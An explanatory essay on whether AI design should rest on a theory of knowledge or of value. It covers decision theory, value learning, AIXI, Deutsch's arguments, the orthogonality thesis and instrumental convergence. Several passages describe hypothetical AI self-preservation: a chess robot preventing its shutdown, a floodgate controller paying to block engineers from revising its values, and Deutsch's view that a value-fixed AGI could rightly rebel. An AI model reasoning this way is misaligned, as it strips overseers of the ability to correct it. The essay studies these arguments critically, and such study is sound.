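# Should AI design start from a theory of knowledge or a theory of value?

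## Theories of knowledge and value, and the two parts of an agent

Epistemology, the theory of knowledge, studies what counts as knowing and how people should form and revise their beliefs. Axiology, the theory of value, studies what is good, what is better than what, and what is worth wanting for its own sake. Both branches of philosophy bear on artificial intelligence (AI) because a machine that acts needs a way to work out how things stand and a standard for judging which results are better. People who think about AI design disagree over which of the two needs more care. On the knowledge-first view, the design should rest on getting the machine's ways of knowing right, and on the value-first view, on getting its values right.

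Hardly anyone describes their position in exactly these terms. The philosopher Babushkina comes close in proposing an "ethics-through-epistemology approach to AI", and *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) contrasts its focus on epistemology with other authors' focus on pedagogy. Most writers address narrower questions, such as how to infer a person's preferences or whether a machine could do without goals, so readers have to piece together the two general positions from those arguments.

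### Knowing, valuing and acting rightly

A woman glances at the kitchen clock and believes that it is ten past eight. She is right, but only by luck, because the clock stopped twelve hours ago. Most philosophers would say that she doesn't know the time. Epistemologists try to explain why not, and how sure she should be once she notices that the second hand isn't moving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology* (2005) describes the field as an attempt to understand cognitive success in its various kinds. Much recent formal work in the field concerns how evidence constrains a person's degree of confidence. This work is the closest to AI, because engineers often represent a machine's beliefs as probabilities.

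Suppose the same woman is offered a better-paid job with longer hours. She can find out the salary, the hours and the commute and still not know whether more money and fewer evenings at home would make her life better. That is a question for axiology, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) treats as mainly about classifying what is good and how good it is. Almost all theories of value count wellbeing as good, according to a reference page on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. They differ on whether anything else, such as fairness or beauty, is good in itself.

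The salary in this story is good only for what it leads to. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses money as its standard example. Money buys a house in a desirable school district, the house secures an education, and the education may be good only for something further. Eventually, the usual argument goes, something must be good not just for what it leads to. Philosophers call that final thing intrinsically good, and everything on the way to it instrumentally good. Writers on AI more often speak of terminal values, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental values, which it wants as a means. A terminal value is a fact about the agent, so it need not be intrinsically good. A machine could have the terminal value of keeping a counter in its memory as high as possible, which few people would think good in any sense.

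Axiology is also narrower than ethics. Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, divides ethical theory into the theory of the good, which is about states of affairs, and the theory of the right, which is about actions. If someone suffers pain in an unforeseeable accident, something bad has happened although nobody has done wrong. Consequentialists connect the two theories by holding that one ought always to do whatever has the best outcome. Others reject this rule and may hold, for example, that it is wrong to kill one innocent person intentionally even if doing so would save five and produce a better outcome. So a complete and correct ranking of outcomes would not by itself settle what a machine may do to bring the best one about. The ranking would still be needed because, as Hurka points out, most non-consequentialists accept some duty to produce good outcomes, and that duty has no content until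 someone specifies what the good is.

### An agent as beliefs plus preferences

Decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, gives knowledge and value each a place in one formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents the standard view that an agent's beliefs and its desires or values together completely determine what it chooses, though the entry adds that not everyone agrees. Hurka observes that in knowledge the mind has to match the world, while in achievement the world comes to match a goal in the mind. Belief and desire differ in much the same way. A belief that doesn't fit the facts is a bad belief, but a desire that doesn't fit them may just not have been satisfied yet.

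The formula gives the expected utility of an act *a*:

EU(a) = Σ P(s|a) · U(s,a)

Here *s* stands for a state of the world, such as "the river rises". P is the belief function, and P(s|a) is the probability of that state if the agent does *a*. U is the utility function, and U(s,a) is a number for how good the agent considers the result of doing *a* in that state. For each act, the agent multiplies the utility in each state by the matching probability and adds up the products over all the states. It then picks the act with the highest total.

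The probability is conditional on the act because acts sometimes change the odds. A smoker deciding whether to quit cannot use one fixed probability of reaching eighty, since that probability depends on the decision. Philosophers disagree about whether P(s|a) should measure what the act would cause or what it would be evidence for. The disagreement does not matter when the states are independent of the act, as in the following example.

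A program controls a floodgate on a river above a town. If the river surges while the gate is shut, the town floods, with a loss of 100. Opening the gate spills water onto a farm, with a loss of 20 whether or not the surge comes. If the gate stays shut and no surge comes, there is no loss. Let *p* be the chance of a surge. Then the expected utilities are EU(open) = −20 and EU(shut) = −100*p*, so opening is better whenever *p* exceeds 0.2.

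| Chance of a flood | Loss to the farm | EU(open) | EU(shut) | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | −20 | −30 | opens the gate |
| 0.1 | 20 | −20 | −10 | keeps it shut |
| 0.3 | 40 | −40 | −30 | keeps it shut |

The controller opens the gate when it puts the probability of danger at 0.3. It keeps the gate shut if that probability drops to 0.1, or if the probability stays at 0.3 but the farm's loss rises to 40. Someone who sees only a shut gate therefore can't tell whether the controller has a low estimate of the danger or places a high value on the farm, which is a problem for any attempt to infer values from behavior.

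Raising the farm's loss from 20 to 40 changes which act is best, even though the outcomes keep the same order: no loss is best, a flooded farm is next and a flooded town is worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives a similar example, in which the chance of rain is 0.6. If being dry but burdened with an umbrella has utility 5, being wet 0, and being dry and unburdened 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the ranking of outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home is better, with an expected utility of 4.4 against 4. A designer who can only rank the outcomes has therefore not said enough to determine what a machine should do under uncertainty.

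A number like 20 can be derived from preferences among gambles, a method used by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose the town council is asked what chance of losing the town would be exactly as bad as losing the farm for certain. If it answers 0.2, losing the farm counts as 20 on a scale where losing the town counts as 100. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy four consistency conditions, the agent can be described as maximising the expected value of some utility function. One of the conditions is transitivity, which means that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit, so doubling both losses in the floodgate case would leave the threshold at 0.2.

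All of this is only a theory of consistency. A controller could follow the formula perfectly while using a forecast with no evidence behind it and a utility function that gives no weight to farmers' deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory states explicitly that such an account of rationality sets aside the more substantial questions of which beliefs are reasonable and which desires are appropriate. Whether the records of past floods justify an estimate of 0.3 is a question for epistemology, the theory of knowledge, and whether 20 is a defensible figure for someone's farm is a question for axiology, the theory of value. The consistency of the council's preferences doesn't settle the question about the farm, because on the usual modern reading a utility function measures what an agent prefers, not what is good.

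### Alignment and value learning

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct fit what people intend or value. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) defines it as ensuring that AI operates in line with "human values and ethical principles". *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* distinguishes the two things this phrase joins. "Values" can mean what people in fact see as desirable, which observation can establish, or it can mean ethical principles, which people come to know in some other way. A survey might show that most of the townspeople would put the farm's loss at 5, but it would not show that 5 is fair to the farmer.

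A designer could write a fixed utility function into the machine. In value learning, the machine instead infers from evidence what people value. The reference page *Value Learning* on the forum LessWrong traces the proposal to Daniel Dewey, who in 2011 suggested giving an agent a pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability that depends on what the agent has observed. The agent then acts on their probability-weighted average. Suppose the floodgate controller assigns a 75 per cent probability to the farm's true loss being 20 and a 25 per cent probability to its being 40. The expected loss is 25, and at a flood risk of 0.3 the gate still opens. If evidence from the farmer raises the probability of the higher figure above one half, the expected loss exceeds 30 and the gate stays shut.

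The controller's beliefs about value changed between those two decisions, although nobody edited a utility function and the river forecast stayed the same. This is why the two views disagree over value learning. A defender of the knowledge-first view can point out that how the controller treats the farm now depends on the quality of its inference. A value-first defender can reply that somebody had to choose which utility functions went into the pool and what would count as evidence for one over another.

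### Three meanings of "foundation"

The claim that one theory should be the foundation of AI design can mean at least three things, and a writer can easily argue for one meaning and think they have established another.

The case for starting from a theory of knowledge can rest on a claim about what intelligence needs in order to exist. A forum post titled *Any Good Criticism of Karl Popper's Epistemology?* lists, among the reasons epistemology matters, that it explains how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, could work. If that is right, engineers with a badly mistaken theory of knowledge may never build such a machine, safe or unsafe. Choosing also requires preferences, because if every outcome has the same utility, every act has the same expected utility, and no forecast, however good, favours one act over another. But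 this does not show that preferences are just as necessary for intelligence. Someone who was indifferent between all outcomes could presumably still think rain more likely than snow, and whether a system that only forecasts counts as intelligent depends a good deal on what one means by the word.

The claim can also concern what designers must settle first to make the machine safe, which may differ from what they must settle first to make it intelligent. Engineers could build an excellent river forecast before anyone had assigned a value to the farm, but it would be reckless to connect the forecast to the gate until someone had. People who accept the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, tend to see the larger danger in the machine's values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that alignment research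 has no concrete theory of human values and has tacitly adopted assumptions from economics, which limit the range of values a machine could be aligned with. But a controller with impeccable values also leaves the town exposed if it forecasts a risk of 0.1 on a night when the real risk is 0.3.

Finally, philosophers ask whether either theory can be derived from the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on epistemology groups some views as consequentialist. On these views, a state of mind counts as a cognitive success because it tends to promote or constitute some benefit, which may be having true beliefs or something as broad as living a good life. Epistemology then looks like a branch of the theory of value. Other theories make value depend partly on knowledge. Hurka describes one that equates a person's good with what she would desire if she were fully informed and rational.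 Applying that definition requires some account of what being well informed involves, but it also requires facts about desire that no theory of knowledge supplies.

A person can give different answers to these questions without contradicting herself. She might think that a machine needs sound ways of forming beliefs to be intelligent, that safety work should still begin with values because companies will improve their forecasts for commercial reasons anyway, and that neither theory follows from the other. Someone else might think that value is the more basic notion because knowledge matters only for the good it does, and still tell the floodgate engineers to fix the forecast first because bad forecasts have caused most of the past disasters on that river. Even if the forum post is right about how AGI could work, that alone gives no reason to think that a better theory of knowledge would make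 AGI safe.

### Training language models

The floodgate program keeps its probability and its losses on separate lines, where an engineer can read and change them, but the language models behind today's chatbots have no such lines. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers feed it an enormous body of text split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To predict well across chemistry papers, court rulings and gossip, the model has to learn a great deal about the world and about what people praise and condemn.

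A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, typically requests paired with good replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many replies or attempts at a task, each output is scored, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and a second model, trained to predict their choices, scores the outputs. In other versions, the score comes from an AI judge working from written principles or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

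It is only roughly true, at best, that pretraining supplies a model's beliefs and the later stages supply its values. Every stage adjusts the same weights, so fine-tuning can change what a model states as fact, and pretraining text is already full of people's preferences. The score in reinforcement learning is a signal that developers use to change the model, not the model's utility function. What the model ends up pursuing, if anything, is a separate question. Developers' own value judgements enter throughout training. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* remarks that companies and researchers "enact philosophy every day" when they choose training data, set up a model's architecture and, above all, run RLHF.

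## The argument that AI needs a theory of knowledge

Long before language models, researchers expected to write down a machine's knowledge as sentences in a logical language. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) argued that doing so required deciding what knowledge is and how a program should obtain it. They called a system intelligent if it has an adequate model of the world, can answer a wide variety of questions from that model, can get more information when needed, and can carry out the tasks its goals require. They divided intelligence into an epistemological part, which represents the world so that solutions follow from the facts, and a heuristic part, which finds the solution and decides what to do. In the floodgate program, the epistemological part would hold facts such as "if the river surges while the gate is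 shut, the town floods", and the heuristic part would use them to find a plan.

McCarthy and Hayes thought that most AI research had gone into the heuristic part, so they devoted their whole paper to the epistemological part. A true description can still be useless to a machine. For example, one could describe the world as particles with forces between them, but nobody could use that description to record that John is at home or what his telephone number is. They called a representation epistemologically adequate if a person or machine can use it in practice to express the facts it actually has. They also proposed to reject as too vague any philosopher's epistemology that would not, at least in principle, let someone build a program that seeks knowledge in accordance with it.

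The program they imagined takes its goals from the experimenter, and they did not say which goals would be good. They allowed that someone might evolve an intelligent program by mutating code in a demanding environment, without solving any of the philosophical problems. Their one warning about safety was that this would be dangerous, because a program whose designer did not understand its intelligence "might get out of control". Developers of language models do not mutate code, but they also only partly understand the systems they build, so the same worry applies. The worry is about what the designers know, however, and it would remain even if all the machine's own beliefs were true.

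### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff published the most ambitious formal answer to the question of what a learner should believe in 1964. Treat everything the learner has observed as a string *x* of 0s and 1s, and consider every program that a fixed general-purpose computer could run. A program *p* that is ℓ(*p*) bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of the observations is then

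M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

The learner divides M(*x*1) by M(*x*) to find the probability that the next bit is 1. In effect, it discards every program that contradicts the data and averages the predictions of the rest by weight. This builds in Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two hypotheses that fit equally well. Solomonoff proved that if a computable process generates the data, the learner's expected squared errors add up to a finite total, however long the sequence runs. Even if told nothing about rivers, the learner would eventually forecast the floodgate's river about as well as someone who knew the exact law behind its levels.

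No computer can calculate M exactly, because no general procedure can determine whether a running program will ever produce its next output. The choice of computer also affects which programs are short, and therefore which hypotheses the learner favours at the start. An essay in Glass Bead argues that turning Occam's razor into a formula does not avoid the problem of induction, which is to justify expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. It adds that the formula creates new problems, namely its arbitrariness and the computation it requires.

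In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter joined Solomonoff's learner to decision theory and called the resulting agent AIXI. At each step AIXI acts, then receives an observation and a number called a reward. Let *q* range over the programs for possible environments that agree with everything so far, and let V(π,*q*) be the total reward that a plan π would collect in environment *q* up to a fixed horizon. AIXI follows the plan that maximises

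Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(π,q)

This is the expected-utility formula with Solomonoff's weights in place of P and the sum of future rewards in place of U. Hutter's theory determines the weights but doesn't specify what the rewards should be for. If engineers connected the reward channel to a water gauge in the town and gave more reward for deeper water, AIXI would flood the town as skilfully as it would protect it if rewarded for that instead. Someone outside the agent still has to supply the value, even in the fullest formal theory of a knower.

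### Deutsch's argument from explanation

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks that this whole approach rests on a mistaken theory of knowledge. He set out his reasons in "Creative Blocks", an essay in the magazine Aeon, of which the Oxford Martin School (2012) carries an abridged version. Deutsch has no doubt that AGI is possible, since the known laws of physics entail that a general-purpose computer could emulate a brain, given enough time and memory. He wants to explain why nobody had made any progress towards it, as he saw things in 2012. His argument can be laid out as follows:

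1. A general intelligence is a system that can create new explanations.
2. Induction from experience cannot create explanations, and neither can training a program to pass a test that someone fixed in advance.
3. Minds create explanations by conjecture and criticism, as the philosopher Karl Popper held, and nobody yet knows how to program that process.
4. So the obstacle to AGI is philosophical and lies in epistemology, not in computer science or neurophysiology.

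Deutsch uses "explanation" to mean more than a formula that predicts well. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he contrasts the Greek myth that winter comes from a goddess's grief with the theory that it comes from the tilt of the Earth's axis. A storyteller could replace the goddess with another god and the myth would work just as well, but almost any change to the tilt theory would spoil its account of why the two hemispheres have opposite seasons. Deutsch calls the tilt theory "hard to vary". *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) treats the ability to generate hard-to-vary explanations as a key challenge on the way to AGI.

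In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) applies the same theory to morality, arguing that if all knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism, so does knowledge of what is worth pursuing. He calls objectives "ideas like any others", which a thinker creates and keeps modifying while thinking. A chess program cannot consider losing on purpose to reach an interesting position, and it plays well because its designers have confined its search to branches that lead towards checkmate. An AGI could enjoy chess, refuse to play it or invent a different game.

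Deutsch infers that fixing an AGI's values would prevent the correction of errors, because people are fallible and their present idea of the good needs improving too. It would also wrong the AGI, which he considers a person because he defines a person as anything that can create explanations, whatever it is made of. He compares building an AGI that cannot help playing chess to raising a child so that it lacks the mental capacity to choose a path in life, and says that such a being would be entitled to rebel. He recommends instead giving AGIs full "human" rights and membership in an open society. He admits that AGIs could be very dangerous, but only in the way that people are.

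### The calendar and the search for hypotheses

Deutsch's best-known example against induction is about the calendar. As commenters quote it in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he saw on thousands of consecutive occasions that the year began with "19", yet was not surprised when it began with "20". A mind that only extended past experience would have expected another "19", but Deutsch expected the change because he understood how people number years.

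One commenter replied that Solomonoff induction handles the case easily, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a program that adds one to a four-digit number takes 40 bits, and a program that keeps "19" in place while the last two digits restart from 00 takes 43. Both fit every year from 1900 to 1999. The longer program has an eighth of the weight, so if these were the only candidates, the learner would give the year 2000 a probability of 8/9. If the learner had seen only the first two digits, it would confidently and wrongly predict another 19. A second commenter argued that people do not study dates in isolation either, but interpret them using a vast stock of other experience. So the example refutes a crude kind of induction, but not Solomonoff's. A commenter sympathetic to Deutsch pointed out that more data alone does not solve the problem, since looking at the calendar every second instead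 of every day would not help.

Deutsch makes a better objection to statistical learning in his 2019 essay. Bayesian updating, the rule for revising probabilities as evidence arrives, can choose among existing guesses but cannot produce a new one. Solomonoff's method avoids this problem by including every computable hypothesis from the start, but for that reason nobody can run it in full. Any real machine has to choose a few hypotheses to examine. When one commenter said that "creativity is just search", another replied that this is as unhelpful as saying that dark matter is just physics. A weaker form of Deutsch's objection therefore holds. A machine could in principle reach a new explanation by searching, but a theory that ranks all possible hypotheses doesn't explain how to find a good one in a reasonable time.

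Popper's followers can describe a learning machine in their own terms. In *Machine Guessing I*, the philosopher Miller defends Popper and holds that using rules to generate conjectures is itself a conjecture. He concludes that machine learning sheds little light on the problem of induction. But if a rule-following machine may count as a guesser, Deutsch cannot dismiss such machines simply for being inductive. Reinforcement learning, for example, looks much like trial and the elimination of error.

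Deutsch can still object to the score. In his essay, he imagines asking programmers for a program that explains dark matter. If they had to list the acceptable explanations beforehand, the program could produce only explanations they had already thought of. This is true of a list, but a test can identify a good answer without containing it. For example, a proof checker can verify that each step of a mathematical proof follows from earlier ones, even if nobody has proved the theorem before.

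### What AI had produced by late 2026

Mathematics is therefore a good place to look for new knowledge from machines. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work, so it is unclear how much of the central idea was the machines' own. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) describes a case without that dispute, in which a startup's AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing theory on the third day of a run.

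These results refute the claim that training against fixed tests can only give people back what they already know. It is less clear whether a proof is also an explanation. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accept that AI can solve major problems but regard solving them as only a proxy for understanding. Some proofs show why a theorem is true, while others establish only that it is. Human experts have worked through and understood the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture.

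The evidence is more favourable to Deutsch on research that has no automatic check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. In Popper's terms, they were weak at conjecture and even weaker at criticism. But these are shortcomings of particular models at a time of rapid improvement, and Deutsch's argument requires the much stronger conclusion that this way of building machines cannot overcome them.

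Deutsch has not changed his view of language models. In a September 2025 interview, Sana's *David Deutsch*, he said that they had perhaps doubled his writing speed and were going in "a great direction", but one almost opposite to that of AGI. Asked what a sign of AGI would be, he said it would be a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is, rather than anything in the machine.

Later that month Deutsch accepted a test that is hard to reconcile with this answer. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates his conversation with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to 24 September 2025. Altman asked him to suppose that a future GPT-8 had solved quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it did so and why it chose that problem, though its output still looked like a language model's. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will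 be true AGI...* reports that Deutsch agreed this would show general intelligence. But OpenAI could presumably reach GPT-8 by further training, without anyone having written the book Deutsch was waiting for. If so, the missing theory would help people understand an AGI but would not be necessary for building one.

Altman's condition about choosing the problem matters to Deutsch. In remarks quoted in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", not about turning given motivations into actions. The 2026 proofs do not meet this condition, since mathematicians had posed both problems years before. Deutsch puts knowledge first, yet if an agent has to choose what matters to it before it counts as intelligent, a theory of intelligence has to deal with value as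 well as knowledge.

### Whether the obstacle is philosophical

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, answered Deutsch in October 2012 in *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet*. He blamed the lack of AGI on weak hardware, scant funding and the difficulty of integrating many complex components into one system whose behaviour depends on all of them. He argued that the obstacles had nothing to do with Popper's philosophy.

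Events since then have supported Goertzel more than Deutsch, though not on every point. Computing power and funding grew enormously after 2012, and far more capable machines followed, without any agreement among their developers about Popper. The difficulty of integration seems to have mattered less than Goertzel expected, since much of the progress came from training one large network on a great deal of text. Deutsch would reply that all this is progress in AI, not in AGI. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Aeon Magazine* (2014), he compares hoping to get AGI without understanding it to hoping that skyscrapers will fly once they are tall enough. The comparison holds only if explanation differs in kind from everything the machines already do, which is the point in dispute.

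Natural selection also produced human intelligence without a theory of it, as McCarthy and Hayes implicitly recognised when they allowed that simulated evolution might work. Deutsch accepts that evolution did this but objects to repeating the process because he thinks it would cause vast suffering. That is a serious moral objection, but it does not show that the attempt would fail. He also reasons that the secret of human intelligence must be small, because apes lack it although their DNA differs only slightly from human DNA. But a commenter in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that if intelligence needs four ingredients and chimpanzees already have three, the fourth could be tiny and still be useless without the others.

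### Whether fixing a machine's values is a mistake

Deutsch's case against fixed values applies only to machines that are persons, and he does not think present systems are persons. He says giving Siri humiliating tasks harms nobody. So on his view, developers do not wrong today's language models by training them towards fixed standards, and granting the models rights would not make them safe. Someone who thinks the models create explanations can take the moral argument more seriously, but would have to give up the claim that nobody can build an AGI without first solving the problem in epistemology.

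Deutsch's point about error applies more widely, because a designer can be wrong about what is good whether or not the machine is a person. The floodgate engineers might set the farm's loss at 20 and learn years later that they had left out the people who live there. Even if the controller cannot revise that figure, the engineers can. Correction becomes impossible only when nobody can change the machine's values or when the machine resists the change. Forbidding a thought is also different from forbidding an act. A judge may believe that a law is unjust and argue publicly for its repeal while still applying it. Deutsch objects to programs "constitutionally incapable" of violating constraints in their thinking, and a machine that was free to criticise its rules but not to break them would escape at least part of that objection.

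Deutsch cites prehistory as evidence that fixed aims are harmful. He believes that early people hardly innovated for hundreds of thousands of years, though they were capable of it, because their cultures trained children to be psychologically unable to deviate. He therefore expects a machine with a single rigid goal to be bad at overcoming unforeseen difficulties, and so less dangerous than people fear. This is a bold interpretation of sparse evidence. Small populations might also explain much of the slowness, though Deutsch denies that population has been the biggest factor. The chess program is also evidence against his view, since it beats every human player despite having a goal it can never question.

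The reassurance about safety has nevertheless persuaded some readers. The forum post *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* credits Deutsch's work with changing its writer's mind after about a decade of believing that AI was humanity's greatest threat. Deutsch apparently still holds the view, since Audible's *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk* (2026) lists a February 2026 interview in which the host set out to learn why he believes that AGIs "will pose no greater risk than humans". In 2019 he argued that an AGI raised without mental shackles among mostly decent citizens would have no particular tendency to become an enemy of civilisation. But children raised among decent citizens are born with human needs and sympathies, and the ability to create explanations does not obviously bring these with it. An AGI might also discover by conjecture and criticism that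 cruelty is wrong but have no motive to avoid it, unless knowing what is good leads a mind to pursue it.

Suppose the town put one of these systems in charge of its floodgate. McCarthy and Hayes's program would look for a strategy it could prove would achieve the experimenter's goal. AIXI would pursue whatever its reward channel rewarded. Deutsch's AGI would choose its own aims, and might come to care about the farm more than the council does, or stop caring about the river. Deutsch insists that nobody could prove from such a program's initial state what it will never think, without running it. The townspeople could therefore understand perfectly how it learns and still not know whether it would open the gate.

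## The argument that safe AI needs a theory of value

A machine could know everything about a river and still let the town flood, if it were pursuing something else. People who hold the value-first view build on that possibility. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence can serve almost any final goal.
2. An agent that pursues almost any goal capably will tend to seek resources and resist interference, and if its goal leaves out even one thing that people value, the outcome can be ruinous.
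3. Ordinary training rewards prediction and approval, which do not single out good goals.
4. More knowledge does not repair bad goals.
5. Therefore value is the component that safety lacks.

No single author states all five steps. The premises come from several writers, most of whom had in mind future machines far more capable than people. Premise 4 depends on whether knowing what is good leads a mind to pursue it, which moral philosophers have long disputed. The other premises also raise difficulties.

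### Intelligence in the service of any goal

Premise 1 is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could have a great deal of this skill and use it only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who minds future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this indifference irrational, but the man could still plan brilliantly, booking all his painful operations for Tuesdays. Anyone predicting his behaviour needs to know how well he plans, whether or not his preference is rational.

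Decision theory makes the orthogonality thesis look almost obvious, because probabilities (P) and utilities (U) enter the expected-utility formula separately. *General purpose intelligence* illustrates this with Hutter's AIXI, which works with any utility function. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky imagines aliens credibly offering a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make many paperclips, and a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same factual questions. Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis says that an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. The weak form, as given in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, says only that some possible design would produce such an agent.

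Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, rejects the thesis. He thinks a tool has no goals except those of its programmers, whereas a genuine agent produces and maintains itself as organisms do and can have only one final goal, to go on existing. Such an agent would treat an instruction to fetch the coffee as a request that it might or might not honour.

Living things are poor evidence for Bruiger's claim. Pacific salmon swim upstream, spawn and die, and some people give their lives for a cause. Bruiger says that reproduction is only a condition for life to continue, not a goal, but that doesn't explain why salmon behave in a way that ends their own existence. The argument that safe AI needs a theory of value also doesn't require agents in his sense. A program that searches effectively for ways to reach some result can do harm whether the goal is its own or its programmer's. And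 if Bruiger were right about self-maintaining machines, every one of them would put its own survival first, which would be a safety concern. He concludes that no AI should be an agent.

Another doubt is about the definition of intelligence. Cannon, in *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that Bostrom and others define it as the ability to solve problems and leave out the ability to decide what the problem is. Deutsch thinks that an AGI must choose its own motivations, so he would presumably say that this definition omits the most important part. If intelligence includes judging what is worth doing, premise 1 is much less obvious. But a machine that can only solve problems could still be very powerful, and Bostrom chose the narrow definition because he wanted to predict what powerful systems would do.

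The thesis is therefore quite secure as a claim about what is possible. As Bostrom notes, it doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligent machine a goal they chose. It also doesn't imply that a bad goal is likely. He thinks a machine that only calculates digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with humane values, but that is a separate claim about engineering.

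### Why most goals might lead to conflict

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) argued that even a chess robot could be dangerous. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so by its own standard it should prevent that. More computing power would let it play better, so it has a reason to take over other machines. If someone changed its goal to draughts, there would be less chess in the future, so it should protect its goal too. These reasons all follow from the goal of playing chess, without anyone programming in a fear of death. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) says that his nine-year-old nephew easily follows the reasoning.

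Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some things, such as survival, resources and better technology, are useful for so many final goals that agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them. Even a modest goal might not prevent this. A machine that had to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to keep checking its count, as long as doing so didn't interfere with anything else it valued.

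The floodgate controller shows how an agent could come to protect its goal. Suppose the engineers plan to raise the controller's figure for the farm's loss from 20 to 40. At a flood risk of 0.3, the controller would then keep the gate shut instead of opening it. By its present figures, keeping the gate shut would lower its expected utility from −20 to −30, so it should give up anything worth less than 10 to prevent the change. This calculation doesn't take into account that the engineers may be right about the farm.

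A real floodgate program would not resist the engineers, because it can only open the gate or keep it shut. To resist, it would need a model of what they are about to do and some means of stopping them. Bruiger makes a related claim that a machine will not protect itself unless someone also gives it the goal of letting nothing obstruct its task. This is true of a program that carries out a fixed list of steps, but not of one that compares all its available plans and chooses the one with the highest expected utility, since obstruction already lowers a plan's expected utility.

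Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the phrase "most goals" a precise meaning. He represents complete ignorance of what an agent wants by drawing its utility function at random, without favouring any outcome. For example, suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose among nine others. Leaving ties aside, each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so the agent will avoid shutdown with probability 9/10.

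Tarsney finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal. But he proves that neither power nor any other convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face. In many situations, then, nobody can predict which option an agent will take without knowing something about its final goals. He thinks the idea predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

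An agent may also choose not to pursue something it would find useful. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) explains that money would be useful for many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that many agents would seek power even if doing so permanently disempowered humanity. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments don't show this.

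Thorstad's objection weakens the prediction of disaster, but it gives some support to the value-first view. He doesn't rob the bank because he has other values that outweigh the money, not because he doesn't know how. A machine would need something similar to restrain it.

### Leaving one thing out

Yudkowsky warns in *Value is Fragile* that a machine could have nearly all human values and still produce a worthless future. He imagines a mind that lacks only the human dislike of repetition, so it replays one excellent experience until the end of time. Another mind seeks the feeling of having made a discovery but doesn't care whether it has discovered anything. He thinks several different omissions would each destroy all value, though not every omission would.

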